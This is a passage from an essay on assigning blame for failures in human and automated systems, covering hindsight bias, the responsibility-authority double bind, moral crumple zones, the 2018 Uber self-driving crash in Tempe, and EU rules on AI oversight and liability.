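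The test's more serious weakness is that a whole profession may share a bad habit. At Eastern, other mechanics would probably also have initialed the work card without checking for seals. The test would clear the mechanics involved, which seems fair, but a reviewer who stopped there would miss a dangerous practice.

Courts have a similar problem. Hugh and Dekker describe a law in New South Wales under which professionals are not liable for negligence if their peers widely accepted what they did as competent. A court can reject a peer opinion it considers irrational, which lets an outsider overrule a profession's bad habit. Hugh and Dekker worry that the law also lets judges choose whichever expert opinion suits their own views.

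### Does this excuse negligence?

If every lapse has an explanation in the system, nobody may seem answerable for ignoring a rule. The American physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost raised this kind of objection in 2009, arguing that hospitals should balance "no blame" with accountability. One of their examples was clinicians who keep failing to clean their hands even where the hospital has made it easy.

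Woods and colleagues exclude sabotage from their assumption of local rationality, but they say little in their last chapter about a practitioner who knowingly and repeatedly skips a sensible precaution. They argue against punishment mainly because it can suppress reports of mistakes, which an organization needs to hear about before they cause an accident. They also argue that organizations often respond to an accident by writing more rules, which makes it easier to find a violation after the next accident.

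*Behind Human Error* cites as evidence studies of organizations that rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes, and the confidential reporting system for American aviation. It says that more reliable organizations treat failures as a chance to learn, while less reliable ones look for culprits. That may be true, but it doesn't show that leniency made the first group reliable. It is also easier for an organization to be lenient when it has few serious failures.

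Dekker and Thomas Hugh argue that people construct negligence after the event, under legal definitions so imprecise that both biases can easily affect the result. They want experts, lawyers and judges to learn about the biases, but do not propose abolishing findings of negligence. This remedy is weak because, as they acknowledge, the known ways of reducing the biases are relatively ineffective.

The hand-washing example suggests a better answer. A hospital can observe whether doctors clean their hands and apply the same penalty whether or not a patient falls ill. That way it states its standard in advance, as the book recommends, and there is no outcome to bias its judgment. The experiments are a reason not to punish someone more because a patient died, but they don't justify waiting for a death before enforcing a known rule.

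The neutral observer test would work badly for hand washing, since on a ward where most people skip it, each of them would pass. Woods and colleagues would still want to know why they skip it. If the ward has too few sinks, or the staff have too little time between patients, a penalty won't do much to fix either problem.

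## Who should answer when an AI-enabled system fails

A doctor who skips hand washing is responsible for an action that he or she fully controls. Responsibility for a failure is harder to assign when a machine did most of the work and a person was supposed to supervise it. Woods and colleagues dealt with an early form of this problem in 1994, when they wrote about expert systems, which are programs that apply specialists' knowledge to problems such as diagnosing a fault.

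### Responsibility without authority

In the expert systems that Woods and colleagues describe, the program controlled the diagnosis. The practitioner entered data when prompted, and the program produced a solution. A practitioner who wanted to think the problem through had to do so separately. Yet the practitioner was responsible for the result, even if the program's solution was officially only advice.

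Once people knew the outcome, they could fault the practitioner for ignoring the program's advice when it was right or for following it when it was wrong. They could also fault a practitioner who rightly doubted the program but then failed to solve the problem alone. At the time, the practitioner could not know for sure which situation applied.

Woods and colleagues call this a responsibility-authority double bind, which means being held responsible for a result without the authority to control it. It can arise without a computer, as it did at one nuclear plant after Three Mile Island, when managers ordered staff to follow written procedures word for word. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory, so workers would be wrong if they broke a procedure or if they followed one that proved inadequate. Regulators could fine licensed staff personally for errors. The workers coped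 by quietly "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said", in one worker's words.

*Behind Human Error* describes limited but consistent evidence that operations handle surprises worse when one party has the authority and another has the responsibility. It cites a principle from Billings's 1991 work on cockpit automation that people who remain responsible for safety must keep effective authority. Effective authority requires more than a formal right to overrule a machine, which is of little use to someone who lacks the time or information to use it.

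### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes what can happen to such a person after an accident. She defines a moral crumple zone as the misattribution of responsibility to someone who had limited control over the system's behavior. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and Elish argues that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology at that person's expense. Unlike the double bind, which exists before anything goes wrong, a moral crumple zone appears only when people assign blame.

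One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the computers stopped providing their normal protection against a stall. One pilot raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled. The nose then rose so far that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again.

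French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback, the pilots' training and the crew's responses among the causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish thinks regulation contributes to this pattern, because a US rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft even though software controls most of a typical flight.

Blame does not always go to the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians repeated the treatment. Lawsuits and press reports blamed the manufacturer and its software. Elish suggests this happened partly because the technicians could not have known about the fault, and partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Her cases show that moral crumple zones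 occur, but not how common they are, because she chose the cases to illustrate the idea.

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, a 2020 paper by Edmond Awad and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people judged short descriptions of hypothetical crashes where a car had killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. The experiment doesn't establish how the blame should have been divided.

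### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

Using the car's data, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". With each switch it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it often treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough, the software predicted she would travel along the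 next lane, as a vehicle would. Uber's engineers had not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second so that it could check whether the hazard was real or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it still did not brake hard, because Uber allowed hard braking only if it would prevent a collision, not just make one less severe. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez turned the wheel almost at the moment of the collision, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

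The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber's setup switched off whenever the experimental software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The Volvo system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but when a British research center staged the crash with a dummy, the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

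Uber's engineers limited the braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not link those collisions to needless braking, but they make the engineers' worry easier to understand. However, their solution relied on the operator to handle the emergencies that the software would not.

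#### The operator and the company

Video showed Vasquez looking away from the road, toward the bottom of the center console, for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Phone records showed that her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, although Uber prohibited phone use. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

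Vasquez disputed part of this. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no activity then. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own.

About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It had installed cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The testing division had no safety department, and its head of operations served as safety manager without any experience in safety. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had never reprimanded her, and it had given her a performance award a few months earlier.

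According to the NTSB, research consistently shows that people are very poor at watching automation for failures and tend to become less watchful as it becomes more reliable. The board called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of this complacency. It still named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight only as contributing factors.

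This ranking follows from comparing Vasquez with an attentive operator. An investigator who compared her car with one that had a second operator and working Volvo brakes could have used the same evidence to rank Uber's decisions first. The NTSB states that it does not assign fault or blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. But LAist's story about Vasquez's plea presented the ranking to the public as something close to a verdict, reporting that the board had found her failure to be the "main cause".

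#### The prosecution

In March 2019 Sheila Sullivan Polk, the county attorney handling the case, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further reasons. *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death* (Meyer, 2019) reports that Polk recommended further investigation of Vasquez. She wanted an expert to work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen that night.

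This was a sensible request. Herzberg appears on the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at night could see much better than the video suggests. The request also resembles part of the neutral observer test, though a full test would have to examine how well other operators kept watching after dozens of uneventful trips.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On July 28, 2023 (Newsday, 2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that a crash was inevitable once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

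Elish, who wrote before the final NTSB report, used the crash to show how moral crumple zones might arise with self-driving cars. I think the idea fits only partly. Vasquez could brake or steer at any time, and she could have obeyed the rule against using a phone. It would have been fair to discipline her for the streaming even if no one had been hurt. She also had the formal authority to take over, so her case is not a pure double bind. But the software did not warn her that it had detected an emergency and was holding back the brakes.

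The idea fits Uber's side of the case better. An operator's lapse was foreseeable, and the company had removed several safeguards that might have kept one from causing harm. Yet the operator was the only one convicted of a crime.

### "User error" and software error

The same question arises when AI tools work on computer systems instead of roads. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's AI coding tools had contributed to outages in its cloud business. Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It also said it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

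"User error" explains little about why one person's permissions were enough to let the tool cause an outage, though Amazon may well have been right about the access controls. The new review requirement does more than correct one user, because it changes the conditions the next engineer will work under.

An investigator could also stop too early at "AI error." Woods and colleagues apply part of their idea of local rationality to machines, since no person or computer can consider everything relevant to a complex problem. In the Uber case, it was reasonable for the software to predict that a vehicle in the left lane would continue along that lane. The prediction failed because the software had misclassified Herzberg and dropped the evidence that she was moving sideways. Tracing the failure to these causes gave Uber's engineers something to fix. They made the software keep an object's earlier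 positions when its classification changed and added the possibility of jaywalking.

In some ways this kind of analysis is easier with software. Uber could give investigators a playback of its sensor data, whereas nobody can replay an anesthetist's thoughts. The analysis is harder with AI systems that learn from data, because their designers did not write each rule and even a complete log may not show why the system acted as it did.

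Local rationality also bears on how much blame a person deserves. If an anesthetist acted reasonably on a mistaken belief, that is a reason to be lenient. But it doesn't make sense to excuse or punish Uber's software in the same way. Elish notes that holding humans accountable is reasonable because machines can't answer to society in a way that serves justice. An explanation of the software's behavior therefore has to include the people who set its limits and chose to use it on a public road.

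### Putting the duty on those who deploy the system

In their 2009 article *Beyond Asimov*, the roboticist Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed replacements for the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which put the duties on the robot. Their first law instead forbids people to deploy a robot unless the humans and the robot, working together, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Their third law requires, among other things, that the robot hand over control smoothly, so a robot that sounds an alarm 0.2 seconds before a collision violates it.

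After the crash, Uber made changes that would have partly met these standards. It put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds. It moved its own radars to a different frequency so that it could keep Volvo's emergency braking on, and it phased out the one-second delay. Arizona had no safety-focused approval process at the time of the crash, and the NTSB recommended that the state require companies to submit a plan for managing inattentive operators before testing such cars.

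European law now contains versions of both ideas. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is close to Billings's principle, though a company could satisfy the wording and still give its overseers too little time to act. The duty was originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it. Most of the Act, including Article 26, does not cover road vehicles, which have their own safety rules.

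The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The claimant must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but courts can presume either point when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

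### When everyone is partly responsible

When many people contribute to a failure, spreading responsibility among them makes it hard to hold any one of them to account. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the "problem of many hands." One example is the Therac-25 case, in which the operators escaped blame. According to Elish, Nissenbaum used it because the number of programmers and executives involved obscured the responsibility of key individuals.

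The Tempe findings could have the same effect, because each party listed can blame the others. Besides Vasquez and Uber, the NTSB listed Arizona's transportation department and Herzberg herself, who had crossed outside a crosswalk with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. It also criticized the federal regulator.

The problem is easier to handle if we separate explaining a failure, compensating its victims and punishing someone for it. An explanation can include everyone whose decisions made a difference. Compensation doesn't require a culprit. Uber could pay Herzberg's family whether or not any employee had behaved badly, and a company is usually better able to pay than an operator.

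Punishing someone requires evidence about that particular person, including what they knew and could have done differently. Vasquez's streaming meets that standard better than her failure to see Herzberg in time. A case against some of Uber's managers might have met it too, if they had known that operators were using phones and done nothing. The NTSB's finding that supervisors rarely looked at the recordings suggests poor management, but it doesn't show that managers knew about the phone use.

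Woods and colleagues warned that lawyers could use a researcher's account of organizational causes in lawsuits over who should pay. That risk gives companies a reason to resist such accounts and is an argument for keeping safety investigations separate from litigation, as US law partly does with the NTSB's reports.

An organization can also reduce the problem of many hands in advance by naming a manager who must approve the system's use and has the authority to stop it. Uber could have asked such a manager to approve removing the second operator while the Volvo's automatic emergency braking was disabled. After a crash, investigators could then judge that decision by what the manager knew at the time.
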